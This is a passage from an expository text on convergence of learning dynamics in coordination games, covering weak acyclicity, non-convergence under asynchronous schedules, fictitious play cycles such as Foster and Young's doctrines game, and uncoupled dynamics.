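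Under random draws, nobody controls the outcome, but the agents settle with probability one, even if their influence on one another is very one-sided. They may still settle on different conventions, for example if the network contains cohesive groups. Apt and colleagues also show that, in games with the join-the-crowd property, a sequence of at most 2n moves by groups leads from any profile to an outcome that no group can jointly improve on.

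### Options on a scale

With more than two options, complementarity still guarantees weak acyclicity if the options lie on a scale and one agent's move up makes every move up more attractive to the others. Kukushkin, Takahashi and Yamamori studied such games in *Improvement Dynamics in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (2005). The two-stage argument extends to these games with a small change.

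In the first stage, agents move only up the scale, and only to best responses. When this stops, each agent is either best-responding or above all of its best responses. In the second stage, any agent that is not best-responding drops to its lowest best response. A drop by one agent never makes moving up more attractive to the others, so their lowest best responses cannot rise. Every agent therefore stays at or above its lowest best response, and one that is not best-responding can always improve by moving down. With k options, each stage takes at most n(k − 1) moves, so the total is at most 2n(k − 1), which is again 2n when k is 2.

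For example, suppose a protocol has optional features that developers add in a fixed order, and each agent chooses how many to support. An agent gains more from a link when both ends support more features, but each extra feature takes work to add. When one agent adds a feature, its neighbours gain at least as much as before from adding theirs. Some sequence of improvements always leads these agents to a stable outcome, even if they form a ring in which each agent is influenced only by the one before it, though they may end up supporting different numbers of features.

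Rival formats such as CSV, JSON and XML do not lie on a scale in this sense. This is why a ring of three agents with three formats may have no stable outcome, whereas a ring with two formats always has one.

### Conditions based on the set of options

Two other well-known conditions guarantee weak acyclicity under best response, but neither directly covers agents choosing between conventions.

One method removes every option that is never a best response, then repeats this considering only the options that remain, until no more can be removed. Apt and Simon prove that if each agent has only one option left, the game is weakly acyclic. Milchtaich's proof assigns each option a *height*, the number of rounds of removal it survives. At any unstable profile, the agent using an option of the lowest height can improve by switching to a best response of greater height. The average height is therefore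 a weak potential.

In a choice between conventions, each one is a best response when everyone else uses it. Every agent therefore keeps at least two options after removal, and the profiles that mix them also survive. Removal can still simplify the problem, because Milchtaich's argument shows that from any profile, best responses can bring all the agents onto surviving options. If the same two options survive for every agent, and the remaining game has the join-the-crowd property, the two-stage order completes the path. A game with ten formats is therefore weakly acyclic if eight of them are poor enough to be removed and the game with the other two has that property.

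Fabrikant and colleagues give a different condition, based on *subgames*, the games that result from taking some options away from some agents. If every subgame has exactly one stable outcome, the game is weakly acyclic under best response.

The proof works up from small subgames to large ones. If the agents start at some profile, all the options that best responses can lead them to use form a subgame.

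If this subgame excludes the full game's stable outcome, it has a different stable outcome. The agents can reach that one, because the result already holds for smaller games. In the full game, one of them would then gain by switching to an option outside the subgame. But the subgame was supposed to contain every option the agents could come to use, so this is a contradiction.

The subgame must therefore include the full game's stable outcome, so some agent with more than one option can reach its own part of that outcome. If that agent stays there, the others face a smaller game with the same stable outcome, which they can reach.

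A game with two stable conventions fails the uniqueness condition. The weaker condition that every subgame has at least one stable outcome does not guarantee that some sequence of improvements succeeds. Fabrikant and colleagues give a three-agent, two-option game that meets this weaker condition, yet six of its eight profiles form a cycle that no improvement can leave. A seventh profile is stable and gives every agent a payoff of 2, the highest in the game. From three of the six profiles, one agent could reach the stable outcome by switching its own option, but it already gets 2 and would gain nothing.

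If three agents have two options each and no agent is ever indifferent between them, the existence of a stable outcome is enough to imply weak acyclicity. With four agents it is not enough, even if every subgame has a stable outcome. The two-stage order therefore works because of complementarity, not because agents have only two options.

### A stable convention that agents cannot reach

With three options, agents may be unable to reach a shared convention even though several are stable. Apt and colleagues construct a game with twelve agents who all have the same three options and no bonuses. Three of the agents form a one-way ring, and all the other links run both ways. If all twelve use the same option, no agent or group can gain by switching.

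But suppose the nine agents outside the ring start on a particular mixture of options. Three of them already get their highest possible payoff. Each of the other six has two links of equal weight, one to an agent in the ring and one to an agent outside it. Each of these six already matches its outside neighbor, so it would gain nothing by switching to match the ring agent. None of the nine can ever gain by switching, whatever the ring agents do.

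The nine fixed choices affect the ring agents in the same way as private bonuses. They recreate the game in which three agents with three formats have no stable outcome, so the ring agents keep switching forever. Neither random draws nor joint moves can stop the switching. So the game is not weakly acyclic, even though it has three stable shared conventions.

This example depends on the starting profile. The same agents would stay together if they all started on the same option, so a designer could avoid the problem by setting a common default.

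### Checking whether a game is weakly acyclic

For a small game, a computer can list all the profiles and work backwards from the stable outcomes. It labels each profile with the smallest number of improvements needed to reach a stable outcome. The labels give Milchtaich's weak potential. If any profile is left without a label, the game is not weakly acyclic. Twenty agents with two options each have about a million profiles, which is manageable, but 100 agents have about 10³⁰, which is too many to list.

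A game is weakly acyclic exactly when it has no set of two or more profiles that agents can circulate within but never leave. Large games often have short descriptions, such as a list of links and weights, that avoid listing every profile. Mirrokni and Skopalik (2009), in *On the Complexity of Nash Dynamics and Sink equilibria*, show that for several kinds of game it is extremely hard to tell from such a description whether the game is weakly acyclic.

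The problem is *PSPACE-complete*. A computer can solve it using memory limited by a fixed power of the length of the game's description, though this may take an enormous amount of time. Every other problem solvable within such a memory limit translates efficiently into this one.

To prove this, Mirrokni and Skopalik build a game in which the agents' improvements simulate a program running on a simple computer with limited memory. One agent's choice represents the computer's internal state, another's represents its position in memory, and one further agent for each memory cell represents that cell's contents. Other agents control the timing. The payoffs leave essentially one possible sequence of improvements, and each round performs one step of the program. The agents reach a stable outcome if the program halts and keep changing their choices forever if it doesn't. Deciding whether the agents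 must settle is therefore as hard as deciding whether such a program will halt, and the program can run for exponentially many steps before it halts or repeats itself.

Deciding whether a game is weakly acyclic is probably harder than deciding whether it has a stable outcome, which is NP-complete on directed networks. Presenting a stable outcome proves that one exists, but Fabrikant and colleagues point out that we cannot expect weak acyclicity to have short proofs of any kind in general.

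The hardness result covers weighted congestion games, in which agents share resources such as roads and heavier users cause more delay. It also covers anonymous games, in which payoffs depend only on how many agents choose each option. The constructions do not require agents to benefit from choosing the same option as others, so they do not show that checking is this hard for coordination games. No check is needed when there are two options and complementarity.

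### When dissatisfied agents try anything

Yongacoglu and colleagues found that agents can settle in more games if those not playing a best response may try any option, even one that lowers their payoff. Several of these agents may move at once, while agents already playing a best response stay put. A game is *generalised weakly acyclic* if every profile has a path of such moves to a stable outcome.

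Their first example has two agents and three options each:

| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 0** | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Agent 1 plays 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

The only stable outcome is (0, 0), but agents who start in the bottom-right corner and make only improvements never leave it. Suppose that agent 2 is dissatisfied at (1, 1) and tries option 0. Its payoff falls from 1 to 0, and agent 1's falls from 2 to 0. Agent 1's best response is then option 0, which gives both agents 9.

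If each dissatisfied agent picks uniformly at random from all its options, the agents settle with probability one from every starting profile exactly when the game is generalised weakly acyclic. Every two-agent game with a *strict* stable outcome, one where each agent would lose by deviating, belongs to this class. If both agents are dissatisfied, they can jump to that outcome together. If only one is dissatisfied, it can switch to its part of the outcome. The other agent's only best response is then its own part, so if it isn't already playing that part, it is dissatisfied and can switch too.

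Ties can still prevent agents from settling. In another two-agent example from the paper, a dissatisfied agent can switch to its part of the only stable outcome, but the other agent then gets the same payoff from its current option as it would from switching to its own part. The other agent stays put until the first, which is still dissatisfied, moves away again. The two agents never reach the stable outcome unless they start there.

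Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that a game with more than two agents belongs to the wider class if it has exactly one stable outcome, that outcome is strict, and both conditions still hold whenever some of the agents' choices are fixed. They conjecture that the stable outcomes need only be strict, not unique. A proof of the conjecture would make the result more relevant to conventions, since a choice between conventions has more than one stable outcome.

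Experimentation does not make the twelve-agent game settle. The nine outer agents are satisfied whatever the ring agents try, so they never experiment. No combination of choices by the ring agents is stable while the outer agents keep their current choices.

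## Simultaneous and uncoordinated updating

Potential functions and improvement paths describe agents who switch one at a time. When several agents switch at once, they can keep changing their choices forever, even in a game with the finite improvement property.

For example, two mismatched agents swap formats forever if both revise at every step. Every improvement path in their game ends after one step, because an agent that switches alone creates a match. But an improvement path changes only one agent's choice at a time, so their joint move from (X, Y) to (Y, X) is not a step on one. If a match is worth 1 to each agent, either switch alone would raise the potential from 0 to 1, but both together leave it at 0.

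In any two-agent game that has a potential and unique best responses, revising at every step produces two separate chains of choices. Agent 1's current choice determines agent 2's next one, which determines agent 1's choice the step after that. Agent 2's current choice starts the other chain. Each chain is a sequence of best responses made in turn, so it ends at a stable outcome. If both chains end at the same outcome, the agents settle on it. Otherwise they alternate between two combinations, each pairing one agent's choice from one outcome with the other agent's choice from the other outcome. In the example, one chain leads to all-X and the other to all-Y.

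*Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) proves that two agents almost always end up alternating if they have many options and the potential of each profile is random. With enough options, they do so within 16 steps at least 99% of the time. In simulations with three or more agents, however, play usually reached a stable outcome. The simulation result is only mildly reassuring for conventions, where the options are few and the payoffs are far from random. The earlier example of four agents split two against two shows that larger groups can also swap formats forever.

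### The non-convergence theorem

Agents that run on separate computers usually don't take strict turns or move all at once. Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing*, asked whether simple rules of behaviour lead agents to settle regardless of when each one moves. In their model, any set of agents may revise their choices together at each step, and everyone sees the new choices immediately. A schedule is *fair* if every agent gets infinitely many turns.

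The theorem concerns deterministic rules with two properties:

- A rule is *self-independent* if it ignores the agent's own past and present choices.
- A rule has *bounded recall* if it uses only the last k profiles, for some fixed number k. It may also use the current time.

A *limit state* is a profile where play settles permanently under at least one fair schedule. Jaggard and his coauthors prove that if every agent's rule has both properties and there are at least two limit states, then for some starting point and some fair schedule, play never settles.

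If every best response is unique, best response has both properties, because each agent's choice depends only on what the others are doing now. Each stable outcome is then a limit state, since agents who start there stay there. So in any game with unique best responses and two or more stable outcomes, some fair schedule keeps the agents switching forever. This is true even if the game has symmetric links, a potential function or strategic complementarity.

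This matters for conventions because a convention has alternatives by definition. If all-JSON and all-XML are both stable, no rule of this type can guarantee that agents settle under every fair schedule. A designer could make one format the only stable outcome, but it would then no longer be a convention. Agents might still not settle, because they can cycle even in games with a single stable outcome. According to Jaggard and colleagues, deciding whether agents always settle is PSPACE-complete when their rules are self-independent and use only the current profile.

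A fair schedule could leave an agent idle for a very long time, but the theorem does not depend on such delays. Dolev, Erdmann and colleagues (2016) prove in *Stateless Computation* that, when agents react only to the current profile, a schedule can prevent n agents from settling while giving each of them at least one turn in every n − 1 consecutive steps. With two agents, this means both move at every step, as in the example above.

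### How a schedule postpones the decision

The proof is easiest to follow when agents react only to the current profile. A profile is *committed* if every fair schedule leads from it to the same final outcome. With two agents, all-X and all-Y are committed, but (X, Y) is not. If agent 1 moves alone, the result is all-Y, and if agent 2 moves alone, it is all-X. If both move, the result is (Y, X), which is also uncommitted.

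Suppose, contrary to the theorem, that the agents settle under every fair schedule.

1. If two committed profiles differ only in agent i's choice, they lead to the same outcome. To see this, let i move alone. It ignores its own choice and sees the same choices by the others, so it does the same thing in both cases, and the two profiles become identical.
2. At least one profile is uncommitted. We can get from any profile to any other by changing one agent's choice at a time. If all the profiles along the way were committed, they would all lead to the same outcome by step 1, but there are two limit states.
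3. From an uncommitted profile, the schedule can give any agent i a turn, perhaps after some moves by others, and still arrive at an uncommitted profile.
4. The schedule can therefore give every agent a turn, over and over, without ever reaching a committed profile. Play cannot have settled, because a profile where agents settle under a fair schedule is stable and therefore committed.

Suppose step 3 were false, so that every set of movers that includes i produced a committed profile. Adding one other agent to such a set changes at most one choice in the resulting profile, so by step 1 all these sets must lead to the same outcome, say all-X.

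Suppose the others move first, without i. The resulting profile differs only in i's choice from the one they would have reached if i had moved with them, which was committed to all-X. If i moves alone next, the two cases become identical, so this case also leads to all-X. Repeating the argument shows that delaying i's turn further makes no difference. Since a fair schedule must eventually give i a turn, every fair schedule leads to all-X. The original profile was therefore committed, which is a contradiction.

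For agents who remember the last k profiles, the proof treats each block of k steps as a single step.

### Technology choice on a network

Jaggard and colleagues apply the theorem to a connected network in which each agent uses technology X if at least half of its neighbours do, and Y otherwise. All-X and all-Y are both stable, so in every such network with at least one link, some fair schedule makes the agents' choices oscillate forever. Likewise, if internet routers have two or more stable sets of routes, some timing of updates can keep them from settling.

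On a line, oscillation is easy to produce: if neighbours start on different technologies and everyone revises at every step, all the agents switch every time. Other networks may need a more careful schedule of who revises when. *Distributed Computing with Adaptive Heuristics* (Jaggard, Schapira and Wright, 2011) gives an example in which Y passes from one agent to the next. In a version with payoffs, five agents are all linked to one another, and each match is worth 1 on X and 4 on Y, so one partner on Y outweighs three on X. Agent 1 starts on Y and the others on X.

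| Agents that revise | What they do | Only agent on Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Agent 1 sees only X and switches to X; agent 2 sees one Y and switches to Y | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | Agent 2 switches to X; agent 3 switches to Y | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | Agent 3 switches to X; agent 4 switches to Y | 4 |
| 4 and 5 | Agent 4 switches to X; agent 5 switches to Y | 5 |
| 5 and 1 | Agent 5 switches to X; agent 1 switches to Y | 1 |

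This can continue forever even if every agent gets a turn at least once in every four steps, but the agents would have to settle if each got a turn at least once in every three. The relay needs exactly two agents to move at a time, which is too few to reach all five agents within three steps.

### What happens without the two conditions

The result for networks depends on how agents break ties. If an agent whose neighbours are evenly divided keeps its current technology instead of always choosing X, its rule is no longer self-independent. When three such agents are all linked and one differs from the other two, only that one wants to switch, because the others are indifferent. All three agree as soon as it gets a turn, so they settle under every fair schedule. If ties go to X instead, the same three agents can keep switching forever, with one agent dropping X each time another adopts it.

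This way of breaking ties helps only when an agent is indifferent, which never happens with two mismatched agents or with four linked agents split two against two.

Jaggard and colleagues use a simpler example to show that self-independence is necessary. A single agent has two options and always repeats its current choice. Both options are limit states, yet the agent settles under every schedule.

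The example for bounded recall has two agents, and agent 2 always copies agent 1. Agent 1 chooses Y if agent 2 has ever switched from X to Y, and X otherwise. If that switch happens, agent 1 uses Y from its next turn onwards and agent 2 follows. Otherwise, both end up on X. The agents therefore settle under every fair schedule, even though there are two possible outcomes. Agent 1 needs to remember only whether the switch has happened, but it may have to remember this indefinitely. The theorem therefore depends on how far back agents can look rather than how much information they store.

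Some learning rules with long memories also work well when timing is irregular. A *no-regret* rule ensures that, in the long run, an agent's average payoff is at least as high as if it had used any single option throughout. Jaggard and colleagues point out that this guarantee still holds when the agent sometimes misses its turn, as long as there is a fixed limit on the wait. But the guarantee concerns averages, so agents can have no regret and still be mismatched at a particular moment.

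### Bad schedules and typical ones

The theorem shows that at least one bad schedule exists, but not that agents are likely to encounter one. The relay, for example, breaks easily. If the agent on Y revises alone, everyone ends up on X. If two agents ever use Y together, neither will leave it and the rest will eventually join them. If each of the five agents independently gets a turn with probability 1/2 at each step, the relay continues with probability only 5/32, so it usually ends at the first step.

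Agents can produce this kind of randomness themselves through *inertia*, a tendency to keep their current choice even when another would be better. Suppose each of the two mismatched agents acts with independent probability p at each step. The mismatch ends if exactly one of them switches, which has probability

2p(1 − p).

The average wait is 1 divided by this number. It rises from the 2 steps already found for p = 0.5 to about 5.6 when p is 0.9 and about 50 when p is 0.99. Above p = 0.5, more eager agents therefore take longer to agree, and if p is 1 they never do. Very reluctant agents are also slow, with an average wait of about 5.6 steps when p is 0.1.

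Larger groups can also settle quickly. If p is 0.5, four agents who are all linked to one another and split two against two take 3.2 steps on average, and 100 such agents split evenly take only about 8. Chance almost always gives one format a majority in the first step or two, and from then on only agents in the minority want to switch. The process can be much slower on sparser networks.

With independent inertia, agents also settle with probability one in more complicated games, provided the games are weakly acyclic under best response. Each agent has some chance of being the only one to move, so any sequence of single moves can occur, and the argument for random one-at-a-time updating applies. Inertia cannot help in a game like the earlier one with twelve agents, where some profiles have no sequence of moves that leads to a stable outcome.

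Inertia also may not end a cycle if the schedule responds to what the agents do. In the ring of three agents with two formats, a scheduler could keep the earlier cycle going by repeatedly giving a turn to the agent just after the lone agent until it switched, then doing the same with the next agent. Ordinary delays are unlikely to follow the agents' choices this closely.

### How much independence is necessary

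Agents may not revise independently, for instance if several revise whenever a shared service restarts. In 2014, Coucheney, Durand and colleagues worked out which random schedules ensure that agents settle in games with a potential and unique best responses. *General Revision Protocols in Best Response Algorithms for Potential Games* (Bosshard, 2016) explains their result. At each step, the schedule draws a set of agents at random from a fixed list, and all the agents in the set revise together. The agents settle with probability one in every such game exactly when the list is *separable*, meaning that some set contains only one agent, that after removing this agent from every set another set contains only one agent, and so on until no agents remain.

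For example, the list {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} is separable, even though agent 2 never moves without agent 1 and agent 3 never moves without both. Suppose the schedule draws these sets in order from a profile that is not stable. If agent 1 is already best-responding, it keeps its choice, and only agent 2 can change when the two revise together. If agent 2 is also best-responding, only agent 3 can change when all three revise. The first change is therefore always a switch by a single agent, which raises the potential. Since this sequence keeps recurring by chance, the agents cannot remain in unstable profiles forever.

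If no agent ever moves alone, some games never settle. In Bosshard's example, each agent picks a whole number from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime larger than the number of agents. All agents get the same payoff, which is highest when their total is a multiple of p. If the total is 1 too high, each agent wants to reduce its number by 1. When two or more do so together, the total overshoots, and because p is prime, it can never reach a multiple of p.

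Agents' updates may also overlap because calculating a best response takes time. One agent can start calculating before another has announced a change, and then act on outdated information. Durand, Garin and Gaujal (2018), in *Efficiency of Best Response Dynamics with High Playing Rates in Potential Games*, studied agents that revise at random times and all take the same time to calculate. Overlaps can lower the game's potential, but the agents still settle with probability one, because a long enough run of moves without overlaps eventually occurs.

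In simulations with up to 250 agents and random potentials, Durand and colleagues found that agents settled soonest when they revised so often that about 78% of moves overlapped. Waiting longer between moves would have prevented more mistakes but taken more time overall. The best rate may be quite different for agents choosing between conventions, since their payoffs are not random.

### Comparison with fault-tolerant consensus

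The non-convergence theorem resembles a famous result in distributed computing. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson considered computer processes that each start with a 0 or a 1 and have to agree on one of these values by exchanging messages, which always arrive but can take arbitrarily long. They proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one process might stop without warning, because the others cannot tell whether it has stopped or is only slow.

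Both proofs start from a situation where either outcome is still possible and show that a schedule can keep it that way forever. But the obstacles to agreement are different, and neither theorem directly implies the other. Fischer and his coauthors allow processes unlimited memory and any deterministic protocol, so their result depends on the possibility that a process fails. In Jaggard and colleagues' model, nothing fails and agents see every choice immediately, but they follow simple rules.

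More capable agents could agree easily if there were no failures. One agent chosen in advance could wait to hear from all the others, then pick a format and announce it for the others to adopt. The agents would have to agree beforehand to follow this procedure.

Randomness can get around both results. Fischer and colleagues suggest requiring only that processes reach a decision with probability one, and the two mismatched agents meet this requirement if they update with inertia.

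## Best response to the whole history of play

Two mismatched agents that both revise at every step keep swapping formats because each reacts only to the other's latest choice. An agent with a longer memory would notice that the other had used each format about half the time. In *fictitious play*, a learning rule that the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, each agent assumes that the other chooses at random with fixed probabilities, estimates those probabilities from all of the other's past choices, and plays a best response to the estimate. Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang (2026), in *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers*, point out that the agents don't need to coordinate in advance or know each other's payoffs.

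Equivalently, the agent can score each option by the total payoff it would have earned against all of the other agent's past choices, then pick the option with the highest score. This version is easier to calculate. If a match on either format is worth 1 and the other agent has used JSON six times and XML four times, JSON scores 6 and XML scores 4.

If two such agents start mismatched, they both swap formats in the next round. Each has then seen both formats once and is indifferent. If they break ties at random, they have an even chance of matching, and if they miss, they get another chance two rounds later. Once they match, they stay matched, because each match raises the shared format's score above the other's. But if agent 1 always breaks ties in favour of JSON and agent 2 in favour of XML, they never match, even though their estimates still approach the coin-tossing equilibrium.

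Theorems about fictitious play usually concern these long-run frequencies, so Fudenberg and Kreps's objection to convergence in averages applies to them too.

### Where the frequencies converge

Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, and Foster and Young (1996), in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, list the main classes of games in which the frequencies approach Nash equilibria:

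- two-agent zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss (Robinson, 1951);
- games with two agents and two options each (Miyasawa, 1961);
- games where one agent has two options and the other has any number, apart from some with coincidental ties (Berger, 2005);
- games of identical interests, where all agents get the same payoff, and potential games more generally (Monderer and Shapley, 1996);
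- games that agents can solve by repeatedly discarding inferior options (Milgrom and Roberts, 1991);
- two-agent games with strategic complementarity and diminishing returns (Krishna, 1991).

Miyasawa's convergence result for two agents with two options each assumes a particular tie-breaking rule, and Monderer and Sela later found a game where a different rule prevents convergence. Their example depends on an agent being indifferent between its options for a given choice by the other agent, which never happens in a two-option coordination game.

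The network model is a potential game if both agents on a link gain equally from a match, however many formats there are. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that convergence can fail outside these classes, using a variant of rock-paper-scissors with three options for each agent.

Convergence can also be extremely slow. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) presents a game of identical interests in which the non-zero payoffs rise step by step along a spiral through the payoff table. With n options each, agents who start at the outer end and revise one at a time, best-responding to the current profile, reach the highest payoff in 2n − 2 moves. Under fictitious play, the number of rounds grows at least as fast as 4ⁿ((n/2 − 2)!)⁴, however the agents break ties. With ten options, this means 18 moves compared with about 1.4 billion rounds,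 ignoring constant factors. The agents slow down at each turn of the spiral because the next option has to make up for a longer history in which it would have earned nothing. This game has only one stable outcome, so the result does not show that agents choosing between conventions would take as long.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that no single power of time bounds the rate of convergence across all zero-sum games. In one of their games, where each agent has 76 options, halving the distance from equilibrium takes roughly 256 times as many rounds.

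The agents' attitude to risk can also affect whether play converges. Liang and colleagues give a game with two options for one agent and three for the other, in which a continuous-time version of fictitious play can fail to converge if the first agent judges options by their worst outcomes instead of their average payoff.

### The doctrines game

Fictitious play does not work in every coordination game, even though each match reinforces itself. Foster and Young showed this in 1998 with an example in which two groups of academics repeatedly announce positions on a scholarly question. There are three doctrines, A, B and C, and each has two versions, such as A′ and A″. Each group wants to announce the same version of the same doctrine as the other group.

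Think of the doctrines as a circle in which B follows A, C follows B, and A follows C. A group's payoff depends on its position relative to the other group's:

| Position | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Same version of the same doctrine | 24 |
| Either version of the following doctrine | 18 |
| Other version of the same doctrine | 6 |
| Either version of the remaining doctrine | 0 |

Two further options, D′ and D″, serve only to break ties. The groups choose them in the first two rounds, which leaves one group with a slight preference for the first version of every doctrine and the other with a slight preference for the second. They then fall into a series of squabbles, in which they announce different versions of the same doctrine:

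| Rounds | Doctrine | Length of squabble |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | A | 2 |
| 5–18 | B | 14 |
| 19–92 | C | 74 |
| 93–466 | A | 374 |

Within a squabble, each group adopts the version the other has just announced, so they swap versions and still don't match. Two rounds of an A-squabble add 24 + 6 = 30 to a group's score for either version of A, but 18 + 18 = 36 to its score for either version of B, so B's scores eventually overtake A's. Both groups then move to B in the same round, but their initial preferences lead them to choose different versions, and a new squabble begins.

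The length of each squabble follows from the two before it. Let t(k) be the length of squabble k, and suppose squabbles k, k + 1 and k + 2 concern B, C and A, respectively. The group that prefers the first versions leaves A when its score for B′ exceeds its score for A′.

1. At the start of squabble k, B′ has just overtaken A′, so the two scores are almost level.
2. During squabble k, B′ gains an average of 15 per round and A′ gains nothing.
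3. During squabble k + 1, A′ gains 18 per round and B′ gains nothing. At its end, A′ therefore leads by about 18t(k + 1) − 15t(k).
4. During squabble k + 2, A′ gains an average of 15 per round and B′ gains 18, so the lead shrinks by 3 per round.

Dividing the lead by 3 gives

t(k + 2) = 6t(k + 1) − 5t(k).

The formula is exact because the gap at the start of squabble k, which is less than 6 points, disappears when the length is rounded up to a whole number of two-round swaps. For example, the formula gives 6 × 14 − 5 × 2 = 74, then 6 × 74 − 5 × 14 = 374. Starting from 2 and 14, the solution is t(k) = 3 × 5ᵏ⁻¹ − 1, so each squabble is about five times as long as the one before.

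This growth keeps the overall frequencies from settling. If the squabbles all had the same length, each would change the frequencies less than the one before, and the three doctrines would approach equal shares. With fivefold growth, the latest squabble takes up about four fifths of the history. At the end of a long A-squabble, A accounts for about 81% of all announcements. Its share falls to 16% by the end of the next squabble and 3% by the end of the one after, then climbs back to 81%. Foster and Young show that the frequencies never come close to an equilibrium in the long run.

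If the groups best-responded to the current profile one at a time, the first to move would coordinate by copying the other's exact position for a payoff of 24, and neither would want to move again. Every best-response path in this game therefore ends after at most one step, yet fictitious play cycles forever. The absence of best-response cycles in a game is not enough to predict what agents will do under a different learning rule.

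However, smaller improvements can cycle. Suppose one group announces B′ and the other A′. The group on A′ gets 0 and can get 18 by moving to C′. The first group then gets 0 and can gain by moving to A′. The groups can continue around the circle indefinitely, with each move raising the mover's payoff from 0 to 18. The game therefore lacks the finite improvement property and has no potential function, so the positive result for potential games does not apply.

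### The merry-go-round game

Foster and Young object that a slight change in the payoffs would make their own example fail, and that one deviation by one group can end the squabbling, because the groups keep matching after they have matched once. An earlier version of the paper, Foster and Young (1995), calls such examples "knife-edge in construction".

To find a more robust failure, they imagine Rick and Cathy, who are in love but not allowed to communicate. Once a day, each chooses one of the pairs of horses on a merry-go-round. If they ride side by side, each gets 6. If Cathy is one position ahead, Rick can see her easily and gets 4, but she can't easily see him and gets 0. If they are on roughly opposite sides, they can see each other, and whoever has to turn less gets 5 while the other gets 4.

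Foster and Young prove that if the number of positions is odd and at least seven, fictitious play from a suitable starting history produces an endless chase. Rick and Cathy take turns moving one position clockwise, each staying still until the other has moved, and they always remain on roughly opposite sides.

In the example with seven positions, the first five stages of the chase last 8, 14, 23, 54 and 78 rounds, and the twentieth lasts 99,719. Each stage is more than twice as long as the one two stages earlier. As in the doctrines game, the latest stages always dominate the history, so the frequencies keep moving round the circle.

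Rick could end the chase by joining Cathy at her current position, but his score for that position is too low. She spent earlier stages one position further back, so choosing her current position in those rounds would have put him just ahead of her, with a payoff of 0. Moving one position clockwise always scores at least as well as joining her. The margin against joining her also grows as the stages get longer, so a single stray choice should not be enough to end a long chase, although it can be in the doctrines game.

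Foster and Young conjecture, but do not prove, that the chase would continue if agents looked at random samples of the whole history and made occasional errors. The riders also lose less from the chase than the academics lose from their squabbles, since the riders get 4 or 5 in each round instead of 6.

In a more practical version, two scientific societies choose dates for their annual meetings. They would get the most publicity by meeting on the same day, but if the dates differ, the earlier meeting overshadows the later one. The failure in both of Foster and Young's games depends on payoffs that differ from one mismatch to another. If two message formats are incompatible, every mismatch is worth nothing, so neither cycle can occur.

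### Agents with short memories

Memory of old rounds keeps the agents cycling, which suggests that they should forget those rounds. Foster and Young recommend this, but only combined with some randomness in the agents' choices. *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Sela and Herreiner, 1997) shows that forgetting alone can prevent agents from coordinating, even when they have two options and every mismatch is worth nothing.

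Suppose a match on JSON is worth 5 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2, while a match on XML is worth 2 to agent 1 and 7 to agent 2. Agent 1 starts with JSON and agent 2 with XML. The table compares agents that remember every round with agents that remember only the last three, and lists agent 1's choice first.

| Round | Full memory | Three-round memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | JSON, XML | JSON, XML |
| 2 | XML, JSON | XML, JSON |
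| 3 | JSON, XML | JSON, XML |
| 4 | JSON, XML | JSON, XML |
| 5 | XML, XML | JSON, XML |
| 6 | XML, XML | XML, JSON |

Before round 5, agent 1, which has full memory, has seen XML three times and JSON once. It scores XML at 6 and JSON at 5, so it switches to XML. Agent 2 has seen JSON three times and XML once. It scores XML at 7 and JSON at 6, so it stays on XML, and the two agents match from then on.

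With a three-round memory, agent 1 has forgotten round 1, so XML scores only 4 and agent 1 stays on JSON. Each agent now gives up its favourite only when the other agent has played its own favourite in every remembered round. This happens to both agents in the same round, so they both play their favourites for three rounds, both switch for one, and repeat this cycle forever without matching.

For every finite memory length, Sela and Herreiner find games in which agents can cycle without ever coordinating. Agents risk this when they prefer different options by a similar ratio. With a memory of one round, each agent best-responds to the other's last choice, so two agents who start on different options can keep swapping them.

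Agents that remember the whole history of play do better. If they break ties at random, two of them eventually coordinate with probability one in almost every two-option game where mismatches are worth nothing. An agent with full memory also coordinates with an agent with short memory. Sela and Herreiner say that these results extend to any number of options. The results are more useful for studying conventions than the theorems about frequencies, because they show that the agents end up matching.

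### Rules that ignore other agents' payoffs

Fictitious play fails to reach equilibrium in some games, and Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that no rule in a large class, called *uncoupled* rules, always leads to equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if an agent's adjustment may depend on its own payoff function and on what everyone is doing, but not on the other agents' payoff functions. Best response and fictitious play are both uncoupled.

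In their model, agents continuously adjust the probabilities with which they choose each option, and the adjustment depends smoothly on the current probabilities. Every game considered has exactly one Nash equilibrium. A rule is Nash-convergent if it leads to that equilibrium from every starting point and quickly corrects small departures from it. The theorem identifies particular games and shows that if a family includes one of them and all games with nearly the same payoffs, no uncoupled rule is Nash-convergent for that family.

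In one of these games, three agents are arranged in a ring, each with two options, and each wants to choose differently from the next agent. Like the earlier three-agent ring, this game has no pure equilibrium. Its only equilibrium is for each agent to choose by tossing a fair coin.

In the proof, agent 1 departs slightly from one half while the others stay there. A small change to agent 3's payoffs would make this new profile the equilibrium, so agent 1 must stay put in the altered game. Agent 1 must also stay put in the original game, because its own payoffs are the same in both games and an uncoupled rule does not depend on agent 3's payoffs. Agent 1 therefore never corrects its own departures from one half, and neither do the other two agents. But play can return quickly to equilibrium after small departures only if at least one agent corrects its own.

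The theorem depends on the rules being deterministic and having no memory beyond the current probabilities. Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that uncoupled agents who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in any game that has such an equilibrium.

### Rules that may use everyone's payoffs

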